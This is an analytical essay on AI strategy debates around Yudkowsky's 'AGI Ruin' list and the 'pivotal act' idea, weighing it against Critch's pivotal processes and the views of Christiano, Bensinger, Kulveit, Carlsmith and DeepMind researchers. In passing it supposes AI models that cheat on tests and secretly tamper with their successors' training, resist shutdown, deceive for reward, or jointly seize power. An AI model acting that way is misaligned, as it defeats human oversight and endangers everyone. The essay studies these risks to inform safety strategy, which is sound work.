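Solving alignment would not remove this problem, because a careless builder could decline to use the solution. *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* also starts from the premise that aligned AGI would leave many unsafe actors unless somebody used it for a pivotal act. The paper concludes that regulation has to hold these actors back, and that the world will need it with or without aligned AGI.

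This conclusion and Yudkowsky's differ over a single premise about politics, and items 6, 7 and 9 depend mostly on it. He writes in item 7 that people can't solve the problem now because other actors, who are about as strong as they are, don't want anyone to solve it for them. If nobody can persuade those actors, or coerce them by ordinary means such as laws, sanctions and treaties, then stopping them will take some extraordinary power, and the rest of his argument follows fairly easily. If ordinary means can work, AI may need to contribute no more than some evidence and some cheap inspection.

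The premise that only a powerful AI could stop the others is reasonable for one AI company facing another. It is wrong for a government facing companies on its own territory, since the government can close a data centre without using AI. It is partly right between governments, because a great power can't overrule another but can bargain with it. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so few governments would have to agree at first. More would have to as the hardware spread, which means governments would also have limited time to act by ordinary means.

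Yudkowsky bases the premise on his reading of history and on the scorn for AGI safety that he saw among some laboratory leaders. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* gives a reason to doubt that people had tested the premise. Its author had collected many reasons for not trying to slow dangerous AI down, wanted to dispute most of them, and had the impression that people came round somewhat when they argued about it in person. These are anecdotes, and the essay counts mild measures as slowing down, such as steering researchers away from riskier work, which would only delay the next builder. But the anecdotes suggest that some people had given up on persuasion before trying it.

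Someone can also accept item 7 and still reject the plan Yudkowsky draws from it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes the item as correct but prefers to reach the same outcome through many institutions.

### Time pressure inside the winning project

Even if Yudkowsky is right and somebody builds an aligned AI to stop the others, the attempt might not succeed. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that AI will improve fairly slowly, in which case the first AGI could not make nanomachines that melt GPUs. It would have to hack into rival projects' software to sabotage them, then set up elaborate worldwide monitoring to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into a nuclear conflict, and the people in charge might not dare to try it.

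*A pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time* raises a stranger problem by assuming complete success. A group of people has been using a technique to raise its members' intelligence, applying each new version to only a quarter of them as a precaution. The group builds a limited AI that uploads its members into computers, gives them unlimited time to think and permanently removes any threat from competing projects. The AI also guarantees that everyone stays sane and that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. A majority of members can vote to launch a final, sovereign AI or to take away a member's vote.

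The most recently enhanced members then discover that the latest version of the technique has changed their values. If the other members find out, they may disenfranchise the newly enhanced ones, whose only chance to influence the final AI is to persuade the group to launch it soon. They may well succeed, because they are the cleverest people in the group. The group would then launch an AI with a goal that nobody had examined properly. A goal can look good for years and still contain a terrible flaw. The essay gives the example of Parliamentarian CEV, a well-known proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want on reflection. For a long time nobody noticed that it would give a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

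A scenario with so many special details is unlikely to happen as written, and the essay uses it only to show that ending outside competition doesn't guarantee calm deliberation. The essay's second case needs far fewer such details. A large population controls the limited AI, and launching the final one takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has the votes now but is slowly losing them to people with different values, as happens in ordinary politics, so it has a reason to launch while it still can.

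Rules could reduce this pressure. The founders might, for example, forbid any launch for a century and have the limited AI enforce the ban. But they would have to agree on the rules before anyone knew who stood to lose by waiting. Defining "pivotal" to exclude acts that gain little time doesn't help much either, because whether an act was pivotal would then depend on how the winners behaved afterwards, and nobody could know that when deciding whether to attempt it.

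So a pivotal act could stop every rival and still not bring the stable period MIRI wanted. A treaty body set up to control AI would also be tempted to hurry if its members expected to lose their votes.

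## Which items fall if the pivotal act is dropped

Dropping the pivotal act means no longer assuming that only a pivotal act can end the danger from AI, though somebody could still perform one. We can test which items on the list depend on that assumption by striking out every mention of a pivotal act and asking whether each item still gives a reason to expect catastrophe.

Item 6 falls because it is the assumption that a pivotal act is needed. Item 7 also falls, because whether a weak AI could perform a pivotal act hardly matters if nobody has to perform one. Item 9 is weakened less. It says that the builders of a safe system "would need to" run it in conditions where it could kill everybody. Without the need for a pivotal act, they would no longer have to do this, but they might do it anyway, because a system that powerful could also earn a great deal of money.

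Items 11 and 30 survive in part. In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that an AI can't build nanotechnology unless its abilities carry over to tasks far from its training, and this holds whatever the nanotechnology is for. He also claims that no pivotal act is weak enough to avoid this problem, and that claim falls. In item 30, he argues that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that field. That claim is disputable, but it doesn't depend on a pivotal act. He concludes that people couldn't check any world-saving AGI output in advance, and this conclusion does depend on one. If the world doesn't need a single world-saving output, many smaller ones that people can check may be enough.

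Items 4 and 5 depend only on proliferation, and so does half of item 26. In that half, Yudkowsky imagines that DeepMind looks inside its own system, finds it planning to kill people and refuses to run it, and that Facebook destroys the world two years later. The other half is that finding such a plan in a medium-strength system does not show anyone how to build a strong system without one, which would be true even if DeepMind had no rivals.

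Items 10, 12, 13 and 14 partly depend on the pivotal act. All four concern the gap between the weak systems people can safely practise on and the strong ones they eventually run. In item 10, for example, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to carry over from training in which a misaligned system can't hurt anybody to conditions in which it could kill everybody. The size of that gap depends on how strong the system has to be. It is enormous for a machine that burns every GPU, but there may be no gap for one that helps inspectors sort satellite images. Without the pivotal act, careful people can settle for less powerful systems, but a company that builds a superintelligence for profit still faces the whole gap.

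Most of the remaining items would be true of a single AI built by a laboratory with no competitors. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training a system on an exact goal does not produce a system that pursues that goal. His example is evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people invented contraception. Item 18 is about reward, which an AI can earn by deceiving the people who assign it. In item 23, he argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterward. In items 34 and 35, on whether several superintelligences would cooperate against people, he even assumes that no single one has taken over.

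| What the item depends on | Items | Effect of dropping the pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| A pivotal act | 6, 7, 9; the conclusions of 11 and 30 | They fall, though builders may still choose to run AI that could kill everybody |
| Proliferation only | 4, 5; half of 26 | None |
| How strong an AI people run | 10, 12, 13, 14; the opening of 11 | Weaker for people who can settle for less powerful AI |
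| Neither | 1–3, 8, 15–25, 27–29, 31–41; the rest of 26 and 30 | None |
| What counts as a plan | 42, 43 | Weaker if the danger can end without one overall plan |

Three of the 43 items in *AGI Ruin* fall completely, and two more fall in part. This count understates the importance of the pivotal act. In the preamble, Yudkowsky counts alignment as solved if anybody survives, but he wants good reason to trust that "a pivotally useful AGI" will not kill everyone. Items 10 to 36 are obstacles to building that AGI. Someone who thinks a much weaker AI would be enough can accept item 16 and still deny that it is an obstacle.

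One defender of the list made much the same point in the comments, writing that many questions about alignment depend on which task people are aligning the AGI to do. He found it strange that people who thought it obvious that somebody would eventually destroy the world had gone years without asking how one of the first groups could prevent it.

If careful builders don't need a powerful AI, the technical items no longer show that their rescue attempt will fail. The items still help show that careless builders' systems will be dangerous, but that conclusion requires only that alignment takes some effort and that somebody won't make that effort.

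### A first critical try for each builder

In item 3, Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He gives five examples of systems dangerous enough to make a try critical. One is a system that its makers have authorised to build nanotechnology, which sounds like a pivotal act. Of the other four, one gets onto the internet without permission and pays somebody to assemble the ingredients, one hacks enough computers to build something smarter, one manipulates people, and one improves itself until it can do such things. None of these four requires the makers to be attempting a pivotal act, so item 3 stands without it.

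The word "first" is misleading, though, if there are several builders. Suppose six companies each launch a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of aligning it (these figures are invented). The chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If each company then replaces its system four times with a stronger one, under the same odds, there are 30 critical tries and the chance that all succeed is about 4 percent. With a pivotal act that worked, only the first company's try would be critical and the chance would be 90 percent, provided the act came before anyone else launched. Dropping the pivotal act therefore makes item 3 harder to satisfy, unless the builders' successes and failures are closely linked or something makes the later tries less critical.

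In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties a critical try to the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single AI might have this advantage without help from others. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single AI from ever gaining it, by keeping power spread out and improving defences as AI improves. If they succeeded, one company's misaligned system could do terrible damage without ending the world, and its launch would not be a critical try in Yudkowsky's sense.

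Several AIs might still have the advantage together. Carlsmith finds this harder to avoid, because the most practical way to restrain one very capable AI may be to rely on others, and those others could join it. They might not need to communicate. During a war, for example, many AIs could independently see a good moment to seize power. People might recover from attempts that came six months apart, but lose control for good if they came within days of each other. With many builders, then, a critical try can be the day the AIs already running become strong enough to take power together, rather than the launch of a new one, and people may not know when that day comes.

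A critical try isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try for anyone who assumes the bottle contains no poison. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. The Moon landing worked the first time, after a lot of practice at lower stakes. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is that people can't practise like this, and he treats that as a separate claim.

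A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes a similar complaint from Paul Christiano, that Yudkowsky often confuses having one critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. This is unfair to item 3, where Yudkowsky says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But the complaint does identify a gap, because item 3 establishes only that failure would be final, not how likely it is. The argument also needs a reason to think that the lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. Yudkowsky supplies much of that reason in items 10 to 14, most of which depend on how strong the AI has to be. So item 3 survives the loss of the pivotal act, but it may lose some of its force.

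### Eight answers from DeepMind

In August 2022, two months after Yudkowsky published the list, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each item from agree to disagree. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports their ratings and comments anonymously.

The survey's eight respondents were only part of the team and spoke for themselves. Some responded to Yudkowsky's text and others to summaries of a sentence or two. The organisers sorted each row of answers by agreement, so readers can't track one person's answers across items. The organisers also regretted asking for a single rating, because people often agreed with an item but thought it much less alarming than Yudkowsky did. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how worried these researchers were, let alone anyone else. The comments are more useful, because in several of them respondents gave the conditions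 under which they would agree.

Item 6 was one of the four items the team disputed most. In their joint summary, the respondents accept that something must end the acute risk period but reject the assumption that it must be a discrete, unilateral action by a few actors. One person mostly agreed with item 6 but thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another thought that humans could end the period without an AGI. A third strongly disagreed and listed better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks of misalignment or helping people write better regulation. This person thought that only a tiny group would want to build an enormously ambitious AGI, and that most of the world would rather have limited systems and would be glad to see the group stopped. They offered little evidence for this beyond the unpopularity of giving AI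 a large role in society.

On item 7, one respondent agreed if "pivotal act" meant a discrete, powerful action that flips the gameboard. Another agreed if the act had to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and a third agreed with caveats about cooperation. A fourth disagreed, suggesting there might be engineering solutions that needed no highly agentic AI, or no AI at all. One respondent accepted item 9 only if "pivotal act" meant an action that flips the gameboard. On item 30, one respondent disagreed because of the pivotal act framing, and another because checking an answer is easier than producing it.

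These answers are good evidence that the items depend on the pivotal act, even if one doubts the respondents' judgement. Someone who agrees with item 7 only under a strong definition of the act is saying that whether the item is true depends on the definition. The main qualification is that people who dislike a phrase may reject a claim because of its wording, and at least one respondent said they disliked the framing of item 6.

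One respondent accepted item 9 on condition that item 5 was true, and somebody, perhaps the same person, accepted item 5 on the assumption that item 4 was true. Together, these answers imply that if the builders can't agree to hold back, weak AI will not be enough and somebody will have to run a dangerous one. On this reasoning, whether to accept items 5 and 9 depends largely on whether cooperation fails. Three of the four comments on item 4 called it unclear, and one of those suggested that cooperation among Western laboratories alone could be enough to end the acute risk period or buy time. That looks less promising in 2026, with China's best open model about three months behind the leading public models.

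Part of item 9 can survive without the pivotal act. One respondent mostly disagreed with the item because of the pivotal act framing, but thought that people would probably run AGIs on non-pivotal tasks that were still unsafe. An AI that designs medicines or runs a company's research could be as dangerous as one that melts GPUs, and its owner would have a much more ordinary reason to build it.

The ratings fit the sorting fairly well. The team agreed most with nine items (1, 2, 8, 14, 16, 18, 23, 28 and 36), none of which depends on a pivotal act. The sixteen items that divided the team most include 7, 9 and 30, as well as 4 and 5. But nine of those sixteen depend on neither a pivotal act nor proliferation, including item 21, on whether an AI's abilities generalise further than its alignment, and item 33, on how alien its concepts will be. The team would therefore still have disagreed with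 Yudkowsky, and with each other, if he had never mentioned pivotal acts.

About a year later, one of the organisers had not repeated the survey but expected that the answers would be similar or would have shifted somewhat towards disagreement. Progress on governance had made them somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation.

### The list after four years

In April 2026, a writer who was not an alignment researcher reread the list and compared it with four years of AI progress. The writer still agreed with most of it but came away with a much lower opinion of Yudkowsky's reasoning, partly because so much of the argument relied on words like "powerful" and "dangerous" that had no exact meaning.

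The writer considered item 4 probably wrong, arguing that training a leading model had become far more expensive since 2022 and that making and running such models required close cooperation among hundreds of thousands of people. Existing governments could therefore prevent it for more than two years if they were serious, even as algorithms improved. A commenter defended the item by citing its later sentences, where Yudkowsky says that restraint only delays the deadline. The commenter argued that somebody in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually manage it, though a treaty would help greatly.

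Both can be right, because a halt of a few years would refute item 4's opening claim that people can't just decide not to build AGI, but would also be the kind of delay Yudkowsky describes afterwards. Whether item 4 is a serious obstacle therefore depends on how long governments could sustain a halt, and the list doesn't establish that.

On item 6, the writer objected that the phrase "pivotal act" suggests one dramatic deed, which leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help. A limited AI could do alignment research, show legislators the danger, or make it harder for a slightly smarter misaligned AI to gather power. On item 7, the writer added that pausing AI progress requires different skills from killing everybody. This is a good objection where the pause works by consent, but it doesn't show that limited help would be enough, and the writer acknowledged that Yudkowsky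 considers such help hopelessly inadequate.

The writer also judged item 8 wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and those skills improved much faster than others. If skills can be separated like this, somebody might build an AI that is very useful for safety but poor at taking over the world, which is close to what Yudkowsky denies in item 7. Other participants replied that companies can push one skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that models trained to be good at engineering also become good at law. Both sides agreed that training on a skill helps that skill most, but they disagreed about how far ahead it can get, and nobody in the discussion had numbers for that.

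On the items that depend on the AI's strength, the writer argued that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Each model's methods only have to work on the next model, and people can then improve them. This would split item 12's drastic shift into many small ones. A commenter answered that danger might not rise steadily even if capability rises in even steps. The risk might stay near zero for several models, and then the next one, though only slightly more capable, might cheat on its tests until the company was using it internally and then secretly tamper with the training of its successors.

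That is a strong reply, and it works without a pivotal act. It requires only that somebody keeps building stronger models and that the tests fail at the wrong moment. If careful builders had to build a machine that could burn GPUs in time to save the world, they would have to take many such steps quickly. Otherwise, they could stop at the last model they understood, provided their competitors also stopped or posed no great danger.

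### Two later cases for doom

Yudkowsky and his colleagues have since restated the argument, which makes it possible to see whether they still rely on the pivotal act. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* in 2023. It has five main premises about AGI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can:

1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
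2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value it.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, people will soon make them capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If the breakthroughs very probably don't come in time, these three premises make ruin very likely.
5. The breakthroughs very probably won't come in time.

None of these premises mentions a pivotal act, but the idea appears in the claims that make up the first two. Bensinger argues that it would be very hard to stop an AGI capable of a pivotal act from adopting dangerous strategies, and very hard to make it want to carry out the act its operators intended. These claims concern the most careful builders, who might use an aligned AGI to rescue everyone else if the claims were false. If nobody needs that kind of rescue, the claims matter much less even if true, and the danger from careless builders remains.

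Bensinger describes the claim that early AGIs could perform pivotal acts as a cause for hope rather than a reason to worry. In his version the pivotal act is a way out, so proving only that pivotal acts are impossible makes the situation look worse. A critic who wants to reduce the danger has to offer another way out.

In the part of the third premise about the spread of AGI, he says that many developers will be able to build dangerous systems, and that some will, unless a pivotal act or a strict enough worldwide ban prevents it. His assumption about how the danger ends is now mostly in the fifth premise, where he says it is very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will arrive before AGI does. He says he only weakly predicts that there will be no breakthrough at all, and notes that his conclusion doesn't require this, since a breakthrough might come and still be inadequate. He also suggests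 that expecting fast, sudden gains in ability may be the main reason he and his colleagues are more pessimistic than others about how well governments will respond. Someone who expects slower progress could accept his first two premises and reject the fifth without mentioning pivotal acts.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes further in this direction. It calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describes alignment as the challenge of getting useful work out of a superintelligence, reliably and without a catastrophe. The useful work doesn't have to be pivotal. This removes the complication in the 2022 preamble. A critic can no longer avoid the technical difficulties by arguing that a weaker AI would save the world, because the book is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence.

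The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* complains that the book shifts between two versions of the claim in its title. The cautious version is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. The bold version drops the condition about techniques. The reviewer is quite sympathetic to the cautious claim but finds the steps from it to the bold one dubious.

The cautious claim needs neither a pivotal act nor proliferation, since a single reckless builder is enough. The prediction that everyone will in fact die also requires that somebody will build superintelligence before the techniques get much better. The deadline and the growing number of builders in items 4 and 5 give a reason to expect that. Item 6, Yudkowsky's 2022 account of how to escape the deadline, adds nothing to the prediction. In the book, he and Soares ask for a halt instead.

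## Whether the change must come from one actor

In April 2022, seven weeks before Yudkowsky published the list, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that no AI company should plan to save the world by force. He had heard dozens of people defend such a plan, and at least a dozen of them weren't joking. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he sets out their reasoning like this:

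1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers don't align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts both premises, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". He denies that the conclusion follows, because a company with an AGI doesn't have to use it to shut anybody down. Long before it builds an AGI, the company will probably have built other systems with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible, and they can help bring in regulation. Critch still wants technology companies to give governments advice and infrastructure, but he objects to one company doing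 all the work and making all the judgements.

A commenter replied that people who want a pivotal act aren't committing a fallacy, but are much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions. The commenter added that assigning the job to the United Nations does little good if most organisations don't worry about extinction, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reply seems right. The argument needs the political premise behind item 7, that ordinary means won't stop the other builders, and Critch doesn't show that the premise is false.

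Critch also agrees that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that knock out electronics. These could stop an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or a country that was building one unsafely. But he doesn't want AGI companies to plan this. Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded impossible in real life, and that if Critch managed it he would change how he spoke about pivotal acts. He suggested that Critch start with something vastly simpler and get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

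### What the intention alone would do

Much of Critch's complaint concerns the years before anyone has AGI. He considers it force to violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Examples include hacking into competitors' computers, destroying their chips with tiny robots, and flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get those competitors shut down.

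A project planning such acts would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that they would cooperate badly with other institutions and distrust new colleagues who seemed too conventional. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Employees would also leave and take knowledge of the plan with them. Other companies would then race harder, partly because they feared that an attack on their hardware might accidentally hurt their staff. In his second post, Critch adds that a chief executive might be nervous about employing such people, because someone willing to break into a rival's data centre for the greater good might one day do the same to their employer.

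Critch gives no examples, but there is some evidence that this kind of fear affects AI companies. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Elon Musk by email that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". The emails became public in 2024 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. As far as anyone knows, DeepMind had no plan to disable its rivals. The episode supports Critch's view that suspicion drives competition, but also suggests that a company can't remove the suspicion merely by having no such plan.

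One commenter thought that the builders' intentions hardly mattered. A company with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would persuade the company to carry out a pivotal act or not, whichever was best. Rivals could foresee this, so the company's earlier attitude wouldn't affect the race. But this holds only if rivals trust that the AGI is aligned, and with goals they would accept. Otherwise, a company afraid of being shut down would probably still be afraid if a competitor's AGI were making the decision.

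Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should use it. The commenter doubted that this norm would make races worse, because people who want to seize power will do so regardless. But competitors would know about the norm, and each would have to guess whether the others' leaders considered themselves good people.

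### The AI immune system

Critch proposed an alternative less than two weeks after the list appeared. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he agrees that humanity needs a large change of course and objects only to having a single person, institution or AI system make the whole change. He calls the change a pivotal outcome, and uses "pivotal process" for the many steps by which many institutions bring it about.

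His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory.

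Critch asks his readers to assume for the sake of argument that this system would make the world safe, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage to build one. He claims only that a process is safer and more practical than an act by one laboratory. The change can happen piece by piece, without setting off alarms about a small group trying to transform the world. Nor does anybody have to staff a laboratory with people who think like "villains", a term Critch takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. (Wentworth uses it approvingly, and sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains, because trying to look good makes them stupid.)

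Yudkowsky replied mostly with questions. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether AGIs with superhuman security skills would rewrite the world's software until it was provably unhackable, even by hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, which alters data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. He asked how the global dictatorship that would run the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused monitoring. He also asked whether it would send AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan, so as to spare civilians, who would control the drones, and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

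Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such proposals are. He wrote that a proposal sounds milder when its author leaves the details vague, and he recommended George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language". He argued that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch was more specific.

A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems tried to supply some of the details. The commenter thought Yudkowsky overstated the danger of attacks like Rowhammer, because an attacker must know the target's exact hardware and software and usually has to get the target to run the attacker's code. A machine is extremely hard to hack if it has fixed software, very few inputs and several separate computers that vote on every answer. The detector could be a cluster of computers that inspected internet traffic and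 sent encrypted alerts, in a rigid format, to a central machine. People would review each alert before anything fired.

Detecting the rogue AI is harder. The commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any particular behaviour. Another participant pointed out that a detector needs frequent updates to keep up with new AI systems, and that every update gives an attacker another chance to compromise it. Suppose, for illustration, that the network inspects a million sites a day and wrongly flags one in a million. It would raise about one false alarm a day. Human reviewers could catch most of these, but they would have to work quickly in case an alarm was real. The first commenter also thought that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would still need explosives, so an American system that found a rogue AI in Russia or China might have to fire something very like a missile at it.

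### A larger pivotal act, or a different plan

Yudkowsky is right about the outcome, because a finished immune system would leave the world unipolar as far as AI is concerned. The system has to cover even countries that don't want to join, since one exempt country could host the fatal project. Each of those countries must eventually agree or be overruled, even if the system is built in parts.

But burning the GPUs raises the same questions. A commenter on Critch's first post asked what the team was supposed to do after succeeding, since every government would consider it an enemy, countries would rebuild their chip factories, and the team would have to defeat the world's armies and probably become a government itself. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones. So somebody has to keep watching the world's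 computers under either plan, and it is no easier to say who controls the watchers if they work for one company.

The plans differ most in how powerful an AI they need. Governments that can close data centres by ordinary means wouldn't first have to align a machine that could kill everyone. They might still have to threaten countries that refused to join, which could start a war. Even so, a plan with many participants is much less likely to destroy the world itself. It also gives people a chance to notice mistakes. If one country's emitters fire on a hospital, its neighbour can decline to install them, although every country that declines leaves a gap.

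Bensinger thought Critch's word "safer" could mean either that a plan is less likely to cause a disaster or that it is less likely to be followed by one. In early 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests. This reduced the potential harm from bad tests but led to much more harm from undetected infections. Similarly, a slow coalition might never destroy the world itself, but somebody else might while it was still negotiating. A pivotal process is therefore less dangerous to attempt than a pivotal act, but it is safer overall only if it has a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

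### Whether agreement is easier to get

Wentworth thought that chance was poor. He argued that governments already had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations for gain-of-function research, yet the world had not banned it. He considered this a much easier case than AI, since everyone knows what a plague looks like and no huge industry profits from the research. The most important problems with AI are hard to notice, so he doubted that showing officials an impressive system would work better.

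Critch answered that Wentworth was considering the consequences of the act but ignoring those of the years of hostile intentions leading up to it. Wentworth accepted that the intentions would cause problems, but wanted to know which aim would reduce the chance of extinction more. Critch had listed the drawbacks of a unilateral act without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to cooperate. Wentworth guessed that aiming for a unilateral act made success multiple orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react.

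The complaint is fair, but the guess is very bold, because multiple orders of magnitude means a factor of at least a hundred. If a company had a one in ten chance of aligning a powerful AGI and using it to stop everyone else, the guess would imply that governments had at most a one in a thousand chance of achieving the same result by agreement. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment has to put the company's chance far below one in ten, which makes the implied chance of agreement tiny.

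Paul Christiano reached the opposite conclusion two weeks after the list came out. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he admits that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy, because it requires a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he was about 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID lowered his confidence. But he still thinks policy is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive. He writes that someone would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer the pivotal act, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence.

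Christiano objects to the idea of a pivotal act itself. He argues that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any particular act being pivotal. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that a misaligned AI might have used to grow. This is plausible, but the help would have to keep pace with the number of capable actors.

His other objection is to plans that use overwhelming power for a limited purpose. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains enough hard power to restrict the world's computers. The same power would let it dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan is.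 I find this the most convincing objection to a lone company acting, and it also applies to a lone government. An American project able to switch off every data centre in China could also switch off much else there, and Chinese officials would not trust its promises of restraint.

### Sharp turns and smooth ones

In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit complained that the phrase "pivotal act" makes people consider only sudden, powerful actions. He understood the definition to exclude a programme with an 80 percent chance of getting another 20 percent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He thought it also ruled out looking for small shifts that might together change the situation.

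Bensinger answered that he was glad to have pivotal processes discussed, but didn't want people to shun pivotal acts. Even if there were only a 10 percent chance that humanity would need one, he argued, it would be foolish to make the subject so disreputable that nobody could plan for that case. He worried that proposals with many actors and layers hide the step that is supposed to save the world, which makes their flaws harder to spot. He also worried that they could slow down the most careful project when it had the least time to spare.

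In the comments on Raemon's post, Bensinger also defended the term against the critic who brought up Chernobyl, who was very probably Kulveit, judging by the arguments. The critic asked for examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Bensinger replied that AGI would be a new kind of event whose effects depend on computers and engineers, and that past events of other kinds are weak evidence about it. The critic thought that the world could turn towards safety smoothly, without any event that anyone recognised as important at the time. Developers might want some kinds of alignment for their own reasons, for example because aligned systems perform better, though the critic did not claim that this incentive would be sufficient.

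Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions* traces such disagreements to whether people expect smooth change or sudden jumps. He thinks that someone who expects a jump in one quantity tends to expect jumps in others. Such a person ends up dividing systems into weak ones that can neither kill us nor help us and strong ones that can do both, and dividing acts into weak and pivotal ones. If change is continuous, there will also be systems in between. A model might start trying to deceive its makers while it was still bad at deception. Developers who tested for this throughout training could notice the attempts, slow down, and show other people a convincing example, which would help Critch's plan considerably.

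But pivotal acts depend less on a jump than Kulveit suggests. A commenter on his essay pointed out that even gradual progress eventually reaches a level at which an AI can kill everyone and a level at which its makers can use it for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky claims that the dangerous level comes earlier, which could be true even if progress is smooth. Kulveit himself writes that continuity does not imply safety. He can imagine people aligning each human-level AI almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, with no idea what is going on.

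Bensinger expects AGI to be an invention, and inventions start working at particular times. He denied that he was reasoning from a general preference for discontinuity. In his view, if AGI arrives suddenly and is very dangerous, people will have to act quickly. Kulveit gave pivotal acts, as people usually imagine them, a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being how the future is saved. He suggested that both sides discuss both options publicly. Neither explained where the numbers came from.

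### What is left of the three claims

Critch clearly keeps the claim that something must end the acute risk period, which is one of the three claims that the phrase "pivotal act" combines. He assumes that an unsafe project will probably kill everyone if the world allows it to continue. Spreading the work among many institutions gives them more ways to stop such a project, but it doesn't remove the need to stop it.

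The claim that the danger must end in one discrete event is harder to judge. A worldwide rule can begin in two countries and spread over ten years. At some point it covers enough of the world's chips to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody needs to plan for that day or even notice it. But if AI goes from useful to overwhelming in a few months, a rule that takes ten years to spread will come too late. So the answer depends on how fast AI improves, which Critch's argument doesn't settle.

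The claim that one actor must make the change against everybody else's will holds only if nobody can get governments to act together in time. One commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and more of one if it has less of the other. A pivotal process needs a much weaker AI than a pivotal act, but its political task is much harder.

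Nobody in the 2022 discussion described that political task in detail. Another commenter noted that the standard pivotal act at least has a clear goal, which is that nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI. The commenter knew of no pivotal process with an equally concrete goal. Critch himself said that the immune system he proposed was only a placeholder.

### Whether evidence has moved governments

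Critch's plan depends on officials changing their minds when they see what AI can do. The early evidence came from the pandemic, which made Christiano more pessimistic. In a comment collected in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit draws the opposite lesson. He says that getting governments to listen and do slightly more sensible things was easier than expected, and he thought that better preparation and more resources could have achieved ten times as much.

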